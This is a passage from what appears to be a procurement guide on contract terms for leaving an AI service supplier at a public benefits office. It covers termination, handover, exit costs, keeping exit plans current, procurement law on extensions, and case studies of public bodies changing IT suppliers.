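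Suppliers often offer to refund their fee for the days a service is down. At the benefits office, that refund would be $6,400 a working day. Clearing one day's backlog would take 24 caseworker days, which cost $14,400 at overtime rates. The office should ask for the higher amount, although many suppliers will insist on a cap. If the service failed for longer, for example because the supplier collapsed, the office would also need its right to the software held in escrow.

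The supplier cannot provide the people, so the office has to handle staffing, training and drills. It could keep a list of former caseworkers in other departments and agree in advance to borrow 20 of them. If they still worked at full speed, they would process another 400 claims a day and cut the growth of the backlog by a third. Managers also need to decide beforehand which claims count as urgent and who may order the switch to manual work, because otherwise the office could spend its first day without the AI in meetings.

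Each caseworker could work without the AI for one day a month, with two people doing so on a typical day. Each would decide 30 fewer claims that day, or 1,200 fewer across the office each month. Making up that work would take 24 caseworker days a month and cost about $115,000 a year, which is the manual-work figure in the fallback table. New staff would need longer without the AI, perhaps their first two months, to learn the rules before they start checking drafts.

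A drill tests the whole arrangement and can be much smaller than the scheduled rehearsals for leaving a supplier. The office switches the AI off for ten caseworkers one morning without warning, gives them the offline copy and counts the claims they decide correctly by the end of the day. If they manage 160 instead of 200, the real manual capacity of the office's 40 caseworkers is 640 claims a day. With nine of them sorting claims, the other 31 could decide only 496, leaving 104 urgent claims undecided every day. The office would then know that it needs at least seven more people on its reserve list.

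## Writing the termination, handover and exit-cost terms

A fallback keeps the most urgent claimants paid, but the benefits office cannot decide 800 claims a day by hand forever. If its supplier keeps failing, or a better one becomes available, the contract has to let the office end the old service without a gap and specify who pays for the move.

British buyers can start from the exit schedule in the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023), its template for large deals. The current text dates from February 2025, with interim changes that September. The *Model Services Contract List of Changes* (2025) lists the exit schedule as Schedule 25, though individual contracts may number it differently. The benefits office will spend only $4.8 million over three years, so it would borrow individual paragraphs rather than the whole template.

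### Break points and termination for convenience

A termination for convenience clause lets the office end the contract even if the supplier is not at fault. It should state when the office can use this right, how much notice it must give, whether it can end only part of the service, and what it will owe. If the clause does not specify what the office will owe, the supplier may claim the profit it expected from the remaining years.

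A fair termination charge repays what the supplier has spent but not yet recovered. Suppose the integrator spends $0.6 million on setting up the service and recovers it in equal parts over the 36 months of the contract. If the office leaves after m months, it owes:

Charge = $0.6m × (36 − m) ÷ 36

That comes to $0.4 million after one year and $0.2 million after two. A penalty of half the remaining fees would be four times as much after one year, and most of it would pay for work the integrator would never do. Some suppliers charge less if the office can leave only on fixed dates, called break points, because they can then plan their staffing. But a ban or a change in benefit law could take effect between break points, so a right to leave at any time, with a charge that falls over time, is usually worth more than the discount.

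The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to ask for a short initial term and a 60–90 day termination clause instead of an exit penalty. It also warns about automatic renewal dates in the fine print. If the office's contract renewed automatically for a year, missing the deadline to object could cost the office $1.6 million.

But 90 days is too short for a handover. The office's tender gave a new supplier 120 working days, about five and a half months, to take over. Under the UK government schedule, 90 days' notice would also count as an emergency exit, so the buyer would have to rely on the weaker part of its exit plan.

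The office can avoid this by setting separate end dates for its payment commitment and the service. Ninety days' notice would end its commitment to pay for the rest of the term, but the supplier would have to continue the service at the contract price until the handover was complete.

### Termination for fault

The office should owe no termination charge if the supplier is at fault, but it has to prove the fault. The clause should therefore define fault using figures that both sides already record. For example, it is fairly easy to check whether caseworkers accepted fewer than 90% of drafts in two consecutive months, while the two sides would be likely to argue over a term like "poor quality".

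Suppliers reasonably expect a warning and a chance to fix the problem before a buyer terminates a contract for breach. GSA's March draft made contractors liable for decommissioning costs if an agency terminated for breach of its political neutrality rules, without giving them time to comply. The June draft added written notice and, according to Crowell & Moring, required the government to give the contractor enough information to understand its decision. Written notice also helps the buyer, who may need to show a court what it complained about and when.

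The time allowed for repairs should depend on how much harm the fault causes. Twenty working days is reasonable if the drafts have become slightly less accurate. If the AI has stopped altogether, the office's backlog would grow by 24,000 claims over twenty working days, so two working days is a better limit.

Some contracts provide ways to fix a failing service before termination. North West Fire Control's *Deed of Contract for Mobilising System Solution* (2025), which covers the software that sends out fire crews in north-west England, uses the Cabinet Office's core terms. These provide for a remedial adviser, an expert who helps to fix the service, and step-in rights, which let the buyer temporarily take over part of the supplier's work. With hosted AI, step-in rights could let the buyer correct a faulty prompt in the integrator's cloud account, but not repair the model in the developer's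 data centre.

The office also needs protection in case it terminates for fault and a court later rules that the termination was unjustified. Without that protection, the office may have broken the contract and owe damages. US federal contracts commonly treat a mistaken termination for fault as a termination for convenience, so the buyer owes only the termination charge.

### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

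Indiana found it hard to prove fault when it ended IBM's contract for a project much like the benefits office's. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, Justice David (2019) describes the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, which the state signed in December 2006 to modernise its system for deciding who is eligible for welfare. People would apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker, and a central operation would process their claims.

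Problems began in the first pilot area. IBM and the state adopted a plan to correct them in July 2009, according to the case-law site Midpage. That September, the state decided to return eligibility decisions to local offices, with more face-to-face contact. It asked IBM to deliver this "hybrid" system, but the two sides could not agree on a price. In October the state gave notice that it would terminate the contract for cause in December, and both sides sued.

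Law360's *Indiana V. IBM* (2014) reports that the trial lasted six weeks and the court heard 92 witnesses. In 2012 the judge ruled for IBM despite its widespread performance failures. A JD Supra analysis explains that the state was already achieving some of its aims, such as greater efficiency and less fraud, and that IBM was improving. IBM had also paid the damages that the contract fixed in advance for missed targets.

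Indiana's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2016 (Indiana Office of Court Services, *State v. International Business Machines Corp*, 2016). The contract allowed termination for breaches that were "material considering this Agreement as a whole", and the court held that this test governed instead of the general law. It compared IBM's work with the contract's performance standards and found that IBM had consistently missed some deadlines. Paying damages for the missed deadlines did not excuse them. The recession and natural disasters did not excuse IBM either, because the contract gave it other ways to deal with those events.

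A trial court then awarded the state $128 million. But IBM kept $40 million for subcontracts that the state took over and $9.5 million for equipment, even though IBM was at fault. Deducting these sums and some smaller fees left IBM owing $78.2 million. An agency that wants to take over subcontracts or equipment from a failing supplier should therefore agree on the price before signing, and specify whether the supplier's fault reduces it.

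The state's award also reached both of the contract's limits on damages, $125 million for direct losses and $3 million for indirect ones. Justice Slaughter, who dissented in part, thought the $3 million limit should have applied to the cost of the hybrid system. IBM had never agreed to build that system, and the state had tried to buy it separately, so he argued that making IBM pay for it left the state better off than if IBM had done its job. The courts disagreed because they considered the hybrid system essentially the same as the one IBM had agreed to build.

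The wording strongly supports Slaughter's argument, since the contract covered the cost of "similar" replacement services. He also warned that future bidders might avoid Indiana or charge more for the risk. A better definition would have prevented much of the dispute. Suppose the benefits office's replacement costs $1.9 million a year instead of $1.6 million, and $0.1 million of the difference pays for a new translation feature. The contract could let the office recover the other $0.2 million a year for the rest of the original term.

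The courts settled the last issue, the date from which the state owed IBM interest, in October 2019 (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019). That was ten years after the termination notice, as long as the whole contract was meant to last. A public body should therefore budget for a move as if it will recover nothing from the old supplier.

### When the supplier stops the service

The supplier will want its own right to terminate, usually for non-payment. A right to suspend the service can be just as dangerous. Suppose the office disputes a $20,000 invoice and the integrator switches off the AI for ten working days. Clearing the backlog would cost $144,000 in overtime, so the office would be better off paying even if the invoice were wrong.

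The contract should let the supplier suspend the service only for a listed reason, such as an active security threat or a legal order, and only for the users or functions affected. If one caseworker's account is compromised, the other 39 caseworkers should still be able to use the service. The office also needs access to its data during any suspension.

The integrator cannot promise that the developer will follow these rules. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company's only contract with the developer of the underlying model is a set of standard online terms that it cannot negotiate. An office buying from such an integrator should require it to switch to the tested second model if the developer cuts off access to its model.

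The terms for ending the service might read as follows:

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Convenience | The Office may end all or part of the Services at any time on 90 days' notice. It shall pay only the charge in the Annex for the month in which the Services end. |
| Fault | The Office may terminate if the Supplier misses a target in Annex C for two consecutive months and does not correct the fault within 20 working days of written notice, or within 2 working days if the AI is unavailable. Payment of service credits does not excuse the fault. |
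| Mistaken termination | If a court finds that the Office had no right to terminate for fault, the termination takes effect as one for convenience. |
| Supplier termination | The Supplier may terminate only if the Office fails to pay an undisputed sum within 60 days of a written warning. |
| Suspension | The Supplier shall not suspend the Services over a disputed payment. Any permitted suspension shall affect as few users as possible and shall not restrict access to the Office's data. |

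### Keeping the old service running

Ending a contract does little good if the old service stops before the new one works. The US and UK standard terms both deal with this, but allow very different amounts of time. The main US terms are two FAR clauses, *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (1991), which covers help for a successor, and *52.217-8 Option to Extend Services* (1999), which lets the government extend the existing service.

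| | UK exit schedule | US continuity clause | US extension clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | The existing service and handover work | Handover work, including training | More of the existing service |
| Longest period | 24 months after the contract ends, extendable to 30 | 90 days after expiry | 6 months in total |
| How it starts | Notice at least 4 months before the end, or within a month of a termination notice | Written notice | Written notice, by a deadline that the agency fills in |
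| Price | Rates in the exit plan, up to a capped estimate | Reasonable costs plus a proportionate profit | Contract rates, adjusted only for official changes in labour rates |

These limits survived the recent overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Agencies have been adopting the new text through deviations, as SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* explains. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 26-02* keeps the continuity clause unchanged, and the official FAR text effective 13 March 2026 still has the 1999 wording of the extension clause. The government has since begun formal rulemaking, including a proposal on contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. Agencies should check the current text before they issue a tender.

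The US continuity clause alone would not be enough for the benefits office. Its 90 days contain about 64 working days, just over half of the 120 the office has allowed for a takeover. Six months contains about 125, which leaves a week to spare if the new supplier starts on the first day. An agency should write its own continuation term if it expects a longer move. It also needs one for terminations, because the continuity clause's 90 days run from expiry.

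The UK periods are generous, but hosted AI models last only about 12 months on average, so the developer might retire two of them during a 24-month handover. The UK schedule requires the supplier, if the buyer asks, to stop all non-critical software changes during the handover. It also forbids changes to software licences without the buyer's consent. This freeze gives the new supplier a stable system to copy, but it cannot stop a developer from retiring a model. The contract should treat replacing a retired model as a critical change and keep the buyer's right to test the new model first.

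The US extension clause fixes the rates but not the model. If the contractor charges by the token, a successor model that uses more tokens per claim would raise the agency's bill at the same "contract rates". The office should fix the price per claim for the whole handover, so that the contractor bears the cost of any extra tokens.

### What the old supplier must do

"Reasonable assistance" is hard to enforce because the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable. The UK schedule lists 28 services the buyer can choose from, including training the new supplier's staff, helping to load and test databases, running both systems in parallel, and letting the new supplier watch the service in operation. The supplier must also provide workload and staffing figures for the previous 12 months.

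The list omits prompts, test cases, search indexes and model settings. Some of these might count as "knowledge reasonably required" for the service, but the office should name them. It should also state the result each task must achieve. For example, "Train the new supplier" could become "train four engineers until they can restore the assistant from the deposited files in one working day without help".

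The supplier must keep meeting its normal performance targets throughout the UK handover. This matters because an outgoing supplier has a reason to move its best engineers to another customer. The buyer can agree to relax a target if the supplier shows that the handover makes missing it unavoidable. The benefits office might accept slower responses to questions, but it would not accept fewer drafts a day.

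The US clause relies more on the old contractor's goodwill. The contractor must use its "best efforts" and negotiate a plan in good faith with its successor, often a rival that has just won the contract from it. In Britain, the supplier must deliver an exit plan within three months of the contract's start, while it still hopes for an extension. The office should follow the British timetable and use the negotiation with the successor only to settle details.

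### Transferring subcontracts, licences and staff

When a traditional IT contract ends, the new supplier may need the old one's servers, software licences and maintenance agreements. The UK schedule lets the buyer choose which of these to take over. The old supplier must then transfer the chosen contracts by assignment or by novation, which replaces one party to a contract with another if the remaining party agrees. Until each transfer is complete, the old supplier holds the contract on the buyer's behalf.

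If something cannot transfer because the supplier also uses it for other customers, the supplier must get the buyer a permanent, royalty-free licence. If it cannot, it must find a suitable alternative, and the buyer or the new supplier pays the reasonable cost. Leading developers are unlikely to grant such a licence to their models, so for hosted AI the buyer would probably pay for the alternative.

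A developer may also refuse to transfer an account that the integrator opened under standard terms. An office that already has its own account, as a precaution against the integrator's insolvency, can give each supplier access to that account in turn.

Some standard terms make a transfer harder. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' published terms, quotes an agreement under which the developer Cohere destroys its customers' custom models when the agreement ends. OpenAI's terms require customers to permanently delete any "Licensed Materials" on termination, according to ConductAtlas' *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*. The integrator should list every such term before signature, and should not end its own agreement with a developer until the office confirms that it has what it needs.

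Staff can be the most valuable part of a handover, because they know why the system works as it does. Under the UK schedule, the old supplier must not discourage its employees from moving and must let the new supplier make its case to them. For 12 months, it cannot rehire anyone who transfers unless they answer a public advertisement. The US continuity clause lets the successor interview employees on site, and the old contractor must release those who agree to move, on a date that suits both sides (FindLaw's *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (2025)).

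Staff-transfer terms suit a call centre with 200 dedicated staff better than an AI integrator, whose engineers may each work for ten customers. Few of those engineers will transfer, so the office can instead name two in the contract and reserve 20 days of each one's time after the handover. The UK schedule already gives buyers access to the supplier's relevant staff for up to 12 months, at the buyer's cost, but only to those who still work for the supplier. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide a qualified replacement for anyone who leaves.

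### Who pays for the handover

The office will need paid help from the old supplier on top of the $0.6 million it expects to spend on a move with portability terms. Suppose this takes 60 days at $1,000 a day. The office could pay for it in three ways:

| Method | Cost in the example | What the supplier gains from | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $75,000, including a margin for risk | Doing as little as possible | A test that the handover must pass |
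| Agreed day rates | $60,000, or $120,000 if the work takes twice as long | Working slowly | A cap on the total |
| Money withheld until success | $240,000 held back, then paid | Finishing the job | An independent decision on whether the handover succeeded |

A fixed price suits work that the office can describe in advance, such as exporting data and updating documentation. The office should ask for this price in the tender, while bidders are still competing. Day rates are better for answering the new supplier's questions, because nobody can predict how many it will ask.

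The UK schedule combines rates with a cap. The exit plan estimates the cost of the supplier's help, and the buyer does not have to pay more than that unless the scope or timing changes. If the buyer extends the help with less than six months' notice, the rate can rise to 1.2 times the original, a multiple the parties can change. But the estimate can come up to three months after signature, when the other bidders have gone and the supplier has little reason to keep the number of days low.

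The $240,000 in the table comes from withholding 5% of each monthly payment for three years. This money is part of the normal fee, so the office pays nothing extra if all goes well, but the supplier has to wait for it and may raise its price to compensate. If the supplier borrows at 8% a year, having an average of $120,000 withheld over three years would cost it about $29,000. This is good value for the office, but the protection builds up slowly, with only $80,000 withheld after the first year.

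The best arrangement for the benefits office is to pay a fixed price for the listed tasks and capped day rates for answering questions, and to withhold some of the money until both are done. This would cost about as much as the fixed price alone, plus whatever the supplier charges for waiting to be paid in full.

The contract should also say who pays these costs. The office should pay for the handover at normal expiry or if it terminates for convenience. If the supplier is at fault, it should do the listed tasks free of charge. Neither standard approach makes this clear. The UK schedule's paragraph on charges makes no exception for a supplier at fault, so the buyer may have to pay first and claim the money back. The US continuity clause simply entitles the contractor to reimbursement of its reasonable costs.

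GSA's final AI clause makes the contractor pay decommissioning costs after a termination for fault, but according to Will, it caps that liability at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the cap is $0.5 million. That would cover a third of the $1.5 million the benefits office would spend on a move without portability terms, or most of the $0.6 million it would spend with them.

The cap also depends on how the agency places its orders. If it bought the $1.6 million service one year at a time, the cap would be $0.4 million, but with a single three-year order it would be $1.2 million. Decommissioning may mean only removing the old system, not installing or testing a new one, so an agency should define decommissioning in its order and say who pays for the rest of the move.

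A cap is reasonable in principle, because few integrators would risk unlimited liability for a $1.6 million contract. The March draft had no cap, and a small company might have had to turn down the work or buy expensive insurance. But a percentage of the order has little to do with the buyer's loss. A cheap system can be costly to replace if a hundred other systems depend on it. Where the agency can negotiate, it should ask for a cap set at the higher of 25% of the order and its own estimate of the switching cost.

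### The final payment

When the contract ends, the parties have to split any bill that covers time both before and after the handover. The UK schedule splits these bills by the day. If an annual hosting contract costs $73,000 and transfers with 100 days left, the buyer or the new supplier pays $20,000 for those days. The office should ask for the same treatment of prepaid tokens, which some suppliers cancel without a refund.

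The UK price for equipment is its net book value (the original cost minus depreciation), less anything the buyer has already paid towards it through fees. Suppose the integrator bought a $300,000 server to run the office's local model and writes it off over five years. After three years, its book value is $120,000. If the office has already paid $100,000 towards it, the final price is $20,000. Without the deduction, the office would pay that $100,000 twice.

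The office should pay undisputed invoices on time and release the withheld money in two parts. It could pay half when the exported data passes the reload test and the other half when the new supplier has processed 2,000 claims a day for ten working days. An incompetent new supplier could delay the second payment, so an independent expert should decide within ten working days whether the old supplier caused any delay. If the old supplier did not, the office should pay it in full.

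## Keeping the exit usable during the contract

The benefits office's supplier must deliver an exit plan within three months of the contract's start, but the office may not need it for three years. By then the plan could describe a system that no longer exists. The contract has to keep the exit usable until then, and the office has to check that it does.

### How an exit clause decays

At signing, the assistant connects to case files, tax records and payments, and the supplier has documented all three integrations. Caseworkers then ask for the assistant to check rents against a housing database, and later to send claimants text reminders. Suppose the office adds four connections a year, and a rival supplier would need 15 days to rebuild each one with good documentation or 40 days without it.

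At $1,000 a day, the twelve connections added over three years would raise the office's estimated switching cost from $0.6 million to $0.78 million if the supplier documents them, or $1.08 million if it doesn't. The ceiling on the supplier's price in a three-year extension would rise from $1.8 million a year to $1.86 million with documentation, or $1.96 million without it. Documenting a connection while building it might take three days, so documenting all twelve might cost $36,000 and could save the office up to $0.3 million.

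Change requests also add features that only one company can run. Caseworkers ask for a button that flags missing evidence, and the integrator builds it with a tool that only its cloud host offers, because that is quickest. This doesn't breach the contract. In *Cloud Computing* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, officials at some agencies said large cloud providers had effectively locked them in without any restrictive term in the contract. The agencies had configured their software for those providers, and changing it would cost too much. The benefits office could ask on its change-request form what a successor would need to reproduce the feature and how long that would take.

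British contracts already include terms meant to keep documents current. One on Contracts Finder, the UK government's website for public contracts, requires a database detailed enough for a new supplier to understand how the service works. The supplier must also keep its registers of assets and agreements up to date "at all times". *Exit Management*, a schedule on the same site, imposes a similar duty for operating procedures. But a supplier can neglect such a duty for years if the buyer never checks the files.

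The employees who know how to run the export may also leave. If there are two of them, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, there is about a 30% chance that both will have left after five years.

### What auditors have found

The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) suggests why buyers miss this decay. Interviewees told the NAO, which audits UK public spending for Parliament, that departments too often put substantial resources into signing a contract and too little into managing it. A central team of 15 people manages relations with the government's 19 largest digital suppliers. Commercial teams also sometimes remove requirements that specialists consider essential for maintaining a system, and count this as a saving. Exit rehearsals would be easy to cut because they cost money every year and claimants never notice them.

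The Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, shows how neglecting the exit can leave a buyer dependent on one supplier. The same large company has supported the system for many years. When the Home Office renewed the support contract, it looked for alternatives, but no rival came forward, and the incumbent won a £48 million contract in 2022. The National Audit Office explains that old systems often become "black boxes" that other suppliers don't want to take over, especially when a replacement is planned. The Police National Computer's replacement was five years late by 2022, and its estimated cost had risen by 68% to £1.1 billion.

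GAO found a similar lack of attention in the US. Five of the six agencies it selected at random had encountered software licences that restrict use in the cloud. Three agencies had to buy the same licences again to use their software in the cloud, and one had to pay to regain ownership of its own data when a contract ended. None could say how much the restrictions had added to its costs. No agency had full guidance on identifying and reducing these restrictions, or had made anyone fully responsible for them. Officials said they had seen few cases and did not consider the problem a priority.

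The sixth agency, the Office of Personnel Management, reported no restrictions. But it was moving its cloud services to a single provider, and GAO warned that this could lock it in. Six agencies are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO studied licences rather than exit plans. It did find a useful precedent in NASA's guidance, which advises staff to specify in each cloud contract how NASA would transfer the service to another company or take it back.

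Buyers also get little practice at leaving. Britain has about 700 private finance initiative (PFI) deals, long contracts under which companies build and run schools, hospitals and roads. The National Audit Office (NAO) warned that many public bodies risk "underestimating the time, resources and complexity" of ending them, according to Civil Service World's *Public bodies may underestimate costs and complexity of ending PFI contracts*. The NAO's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* reports that 182 of the 328 authorities with such contracts have only one. A building is in some ways easier to hand over than an AI system, but the benefits office has the same inexperience. It may change its main supplier once a decade, so its staff can learn to do it only by rehearsing.

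### Warning signs

The office can measure most forms of decay. The limits below are invented, and an office should adjust them after its first year.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented connections | Compare the live system with the supplier's register | A connection has been missing for 20 working days |
| Features that depend on one company | Count functions that use tools only the supplier or host offers | The count rises two years in a row |
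| Stale documents | Ask an engineer new to the system to follow the restore instructions | The engineer has to ask the supplier for help |
| Lost knowledge | Count office staff who have run an export themselves | Fewer than three remain |
| Weak second model | Compare how many drafts caseworkers accept from each model | The gap exceeds 10 percentage points |
| Slow manual work | Count claims per caseworker in a drill | The average falls below 20 a day |
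| Rising switching cost | Update the estimate made before signing | It exceeds $0.75 million |
| Lack of rivals | Ask other suppliers whether they would bid | Fewer than two say yes |

A proprietary feature can still be worth having. The missing-evidence button adds perhaps $40,000 to the cost of leaving, but if it saves each of the 40 caseworkers ten minutes a day, it is worth more than $80,000 a year. In that case, the office should accept the button and add the $40,000 to its estimate of the cost of leaving.

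The lack of rivals is the hardest sign to reverse, because the office can write missing documents in a few weeks but cannot quickly create a competitor. Talking to two or three other suppliers each year takes little effort and would reveal the problem well before the contract ends.

### A yearly calendar

The office could spread four exercises over the year, using tests that the contract already defines:

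| When | Exercise | Result needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trial export and reload | All records load into a system the supplier does not control, and pass the agreed tests | $10,000 |
| March and September | Test on the second model | Caseworkers accept nearly as many drafts as from the main model | $5,600 |
| Any day from April to June | Fallback drill without warning | Ten caseworkers correctly decide 200 claims without the AI | $3,600 |
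| November | Updated exit plan and cost estimate | The plan reflects the year's results, and a rival has checked the estimate | $10,000 |

The total is about $29,000, less than 2% of the supplier's yearly fee. Most of it pays for specialists' time. The drill costs $3,600 because the ten caseworkers decide 300 fewer claims that day and the office needs six days of overtime to catch up.

The supplier should get only five working days' notice of the trial export, because with much longer notice it could tidy its records for the export and neglect them for the rest of the year. The trial also creates a second copy of sensitive claims, so the office should load that copy onto its own secure machines and delete it after the tests.

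The first full round has to take place in the first year. If a tender takes nine months and a takeover five and a half, the office must decide by about month 21 whether to leave at month 36. A rehearsal in the third year would come too late to affect that decision.

Payment should depend only on the parts the supplier controls, such as the export. The contract condition from the tender lets the office withhold 5% of the monthly charge, about $6,700, until the supplier corrects faulty handover materials. That may be too little to make the supplier act quickly. Suppose a repair costs the supplier $20,000. If it waits three months and then gets all the withheld money back, the delay costs it less than $300 in interest at 8% a year.

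A stronger term would let the office keep the money permanently once a repair is 20 working days late. If that money is 10% of the monthly charge, the supplier would lose more than the cost of the repair within two months. Bidders will accept this more readily if the tender includes the tests, so that they can see what they would have to do to pass.

### What banks have to do

The European Union already requires this kind of preparation from banks, insurers and other financial companies under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (European Union, 2022), which has applied since January 2025. A company that relies on outside technology for a critical or important function must be able to leave its provider without disrupting its business, breaching other rules or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and have a written exit plan that is "sufficiently tested and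 reviewed periodically". The amount of testing required depends partly on the company's size and risks, so a small insurer can do less than a large bank.

Early evidence on compliance is patchy. *The First Year of DORA* (Schmeisser, 2026) reports that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, found many contracts with technology providers had no exit plan, and that plans were rarer for services that companies considered easy to replace. Schmeisser writes for a company that sells DORA software. Some of the missing plans may not have been required, because the duty covers only critical or important functions. Thomas Murray (2026), a risk consultancy, also lists "outdated or untested recovery plans" among BaFin's findings, though a recovery plan may deal with an outage rather than a change of provider.

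It makes sense to plan first for the services that are hardest to replace. But a service that was easy to replace at signing may become harder to replace later, and a company without a plan is less likely to notice.

The best figures come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and describe the end of 2023, before DORA applied. In the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), banks rated 82% of the critical functions they bought from outside providers as difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. More encouragingly, the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) shows that the share banks called impossible to move fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share they called difficult rose. These are the banks' own judgments, and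 probably few have tested them by leaving a provider.

Banks were already subject to European outsourcing guidelines, but 9.9% of critical functions did not comply, down two percentage points from the year before. Earlier, in February 2024, the ECB reported that banks had not audited 60% of their non-compliant critical contracts in the previous three years. This is a poor result for a closely supervised industry, because the contracts that break the rules are the ones banks most need to check.

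According to KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026*, supervisors have carried out DORA inspections in countries including Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece. They increasingly focus on whether a bank's arrangements work in practice, and they also examine exit strategies. The benefits office has no equivalent inspector, but it could ask its auditor to attend one exercise a year and report the result to someone outside the team that manages the contract.

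### Extending a contract because leaving is hard

An office that has not kept its exit usable will want to keep its supplier for longer. Procurement law limits extensions without competition because they deny other companies the chance to bid for the work.

The EU's 2014 procurement directive lists the cases in which a buyer may change a running contract. The safest case is an extension option set out clearly in the original tender. Article 72 also lets the buyer add necessary services from the same supplier if switching suppliers is not possible for economic or technical reasons, such as compatibility with the existing system, and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate substantial costs. The price can rise by no more than 50% of the original contract's value. On the office's $4.8 million contract, that is $2.4 million, which would pay for 18 months.

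Courts read these exceptions strictly. De Bandt's *Clarifications from the CJEU about the notion “modification of contracts during their term”* describes a recent judgment on construction work, C-820/24. Under that judgment, a buyer cannot keep a contract open for changes by delaying payment once the contractor has finished, the buyer has accepted the work and the final invoice has arrived. The benefits office plans to withhold part of its supplier's payment until the handover succeeds, but it should not expect the unpaid balance to let it reopen the contract for changes later.

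In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 governs contracts from procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025. Lengthening a contract by more than 10% of its maximum term is a substantial change, which the Act allows only under certain exceptions. For a three-year contract with no options to extend, 10% is about three and a half months, which is two months less than the office has allowed for a takeover. One exception resembles the EU's rule on compatibility and has the same 50% limit. The office would be safer if the original tender included an option to extend the contract for long enough to cover both a new competition and the handover.

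A buyer can also give its old supplier a new contract without competition, which is called a direct award. EU law permits this if only one company can do the work, either for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights such as copyright. There must be no reasonable alternative, and the buyer must not have artificially narrowed its requirements to suit that company. The British Act has similar grounds. It also allows a direct award for the existing supplier to extend or partly replace what it already provides, if another company's product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The buyer must first publish a notice, which gives rivals a chance to object.

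### When the buyer created the exclusivity

In *Česká republika* (C-578/23), decided on 9 January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited an argument that locked-in buyers often make, that only their current supplier has the rights or knowledge to continue. The case concerns a tax system that the Czech finance ministry ordered from IBM in 1992, under a contract that left IBM's Czech subsidiary with the rights to the source code. In 2016, the tax authority gave that subsidiary a maintenance contract worth about €1.3 million without publishing a tender, which the Czech competition authority found unlawful.

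The tax authority argued in its defence that IBM had been the only company able to do the work in 1992 and had since refused to transfer the copyright. It said the system would have become unusable without maintenance, and that a completely new one would not have made financial sense. The competition authority replied that the need for maintenance was foreseeable in 1992, and that the state had relied on its dependence on IBM instead of opening the work to competition.

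The court held that a buyer may not use a supplier's exclusive rights to justify a direct award if the buyer is responsible for the exclusivity. The buyer has to do everything that can reasonably be expected to avoid a direct award. It fails that test if it could have got what it wanted without creating the exclusivity, or if it had a realistic and affordable way to end it. The buyer must prove its case, and it makes no difference that it never intended to restrict competition.

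The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national courts must look at the whole period from the first contract to the direct award. The Czech Republic joined the EU in May 2004, so the authority was not responsible merely because of a contract signed before EU procurement law applied to it. But the authority then had almost 12 years to tender for a new system. The court left the Czech judges to decide whether it had a reasonable way out during those years.

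The judgment interprets a 2004 directive that the 2014 directive has replaced. The judgment's reasoning should carry over, because the 2014 directive also treats direct awards as exceptions and adds the test of reasonable alternatives. Lexgo's *Contracting authorities must actively avoid lock-in with IT suppliers* (2025) describes the ruling as particularly relevant to IT. British courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

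An EU benefits office that signs away its prompts and test cases today would have a much weaker defence than the Czech authority, because model terms on handover are already available and EU law has applied from the start. Records from its yearly exercises showing that it tested the exit, paid for repairs and asked rivals for quotes would be good evidence that it did what it reasonably could, while records of three failed exports with no response would be evidence that it did not.

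The ruling is less helpful to a buyer that is already locked in. The court did not explain how the tax authority should have kept collecting taxes if it could not lawfully hire IBM. The exception for extreme urgency would not help, because it also excludes emergencies that the buyer caused. Most authorities would risk a fine rather than let their tax system stop working. A short contract lasting only until a new supplier can take over would at least limit the breach, and the buyer should start the tender on the day it signs.

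## What happened when public bodies tried to leave

A rehearsal can test whether the benefits office's exit works on an ordinary day, but it leaves out rival bidders, ministers and legal challenges. Four public bodies have faced these. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, had to replace a contract called Aspire. The Post Office is trying to replace Horizon, the computer system in its branches. NHS England had to decide whether to keep Palantir as the supplier of a national data platform. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude from its systems.

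Only the Pentagon's case is purely about an AI model. The others involve large IT systems, whose buyers face many of the same problems. Indiana had to prove that IBM was at fault before it could leave cheaply, and AllHere's collapse left Los Angeles no choice. HMRC, the Post Office and NHS England could have let their contracts end. Their difficulties came mainly from technology, staffing and time, which contract wording can only partly control.

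| Case | What allowed the buyer to leave | What was hard to move | Time | Cost | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspire | Expiry in June 2017 | Most of the department's IT, and the skill to oversee it | Replacement due to finish in 2020 | £700m budget | Late preparation, and the risk to tax collection |
| Horizon | Expiry, which the Post Office repeatedly postponed | A system that branches use all day | Third delay in signing a new contract by June 2026 | Not final until signature | No replacement was ready |
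| NHS platform | A choice not to extend after three years | Work built with Palantir's own tools | Exit possible in March 2027, now due in March 2029 | Up to £330m over seven years for the service itself | Too little time to find a successor |
| Claude at the Pentagon | A government order | Security approvals and users' habits | Six months allowed | Re-testing, recertification and retraining | A political dispute, still in court |

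### The tax authority's two exits

In 2004 HMRC's predecessor, the Inland Revenue, changed its main IT supplier from EDS to Capgemini. The National Audit Office called this the first time that a public body had reopened a major IT contract to competition and changed supplier without any loss of service to taxpayers.

The department spent £75 million on procurement and transition. To encourage competition, it paid part of the bidders' costs and helped pay for the move. A company that bids against an incumbent may spend heavily on a tender it will probably lose, so good rivals sometimes don't bid.

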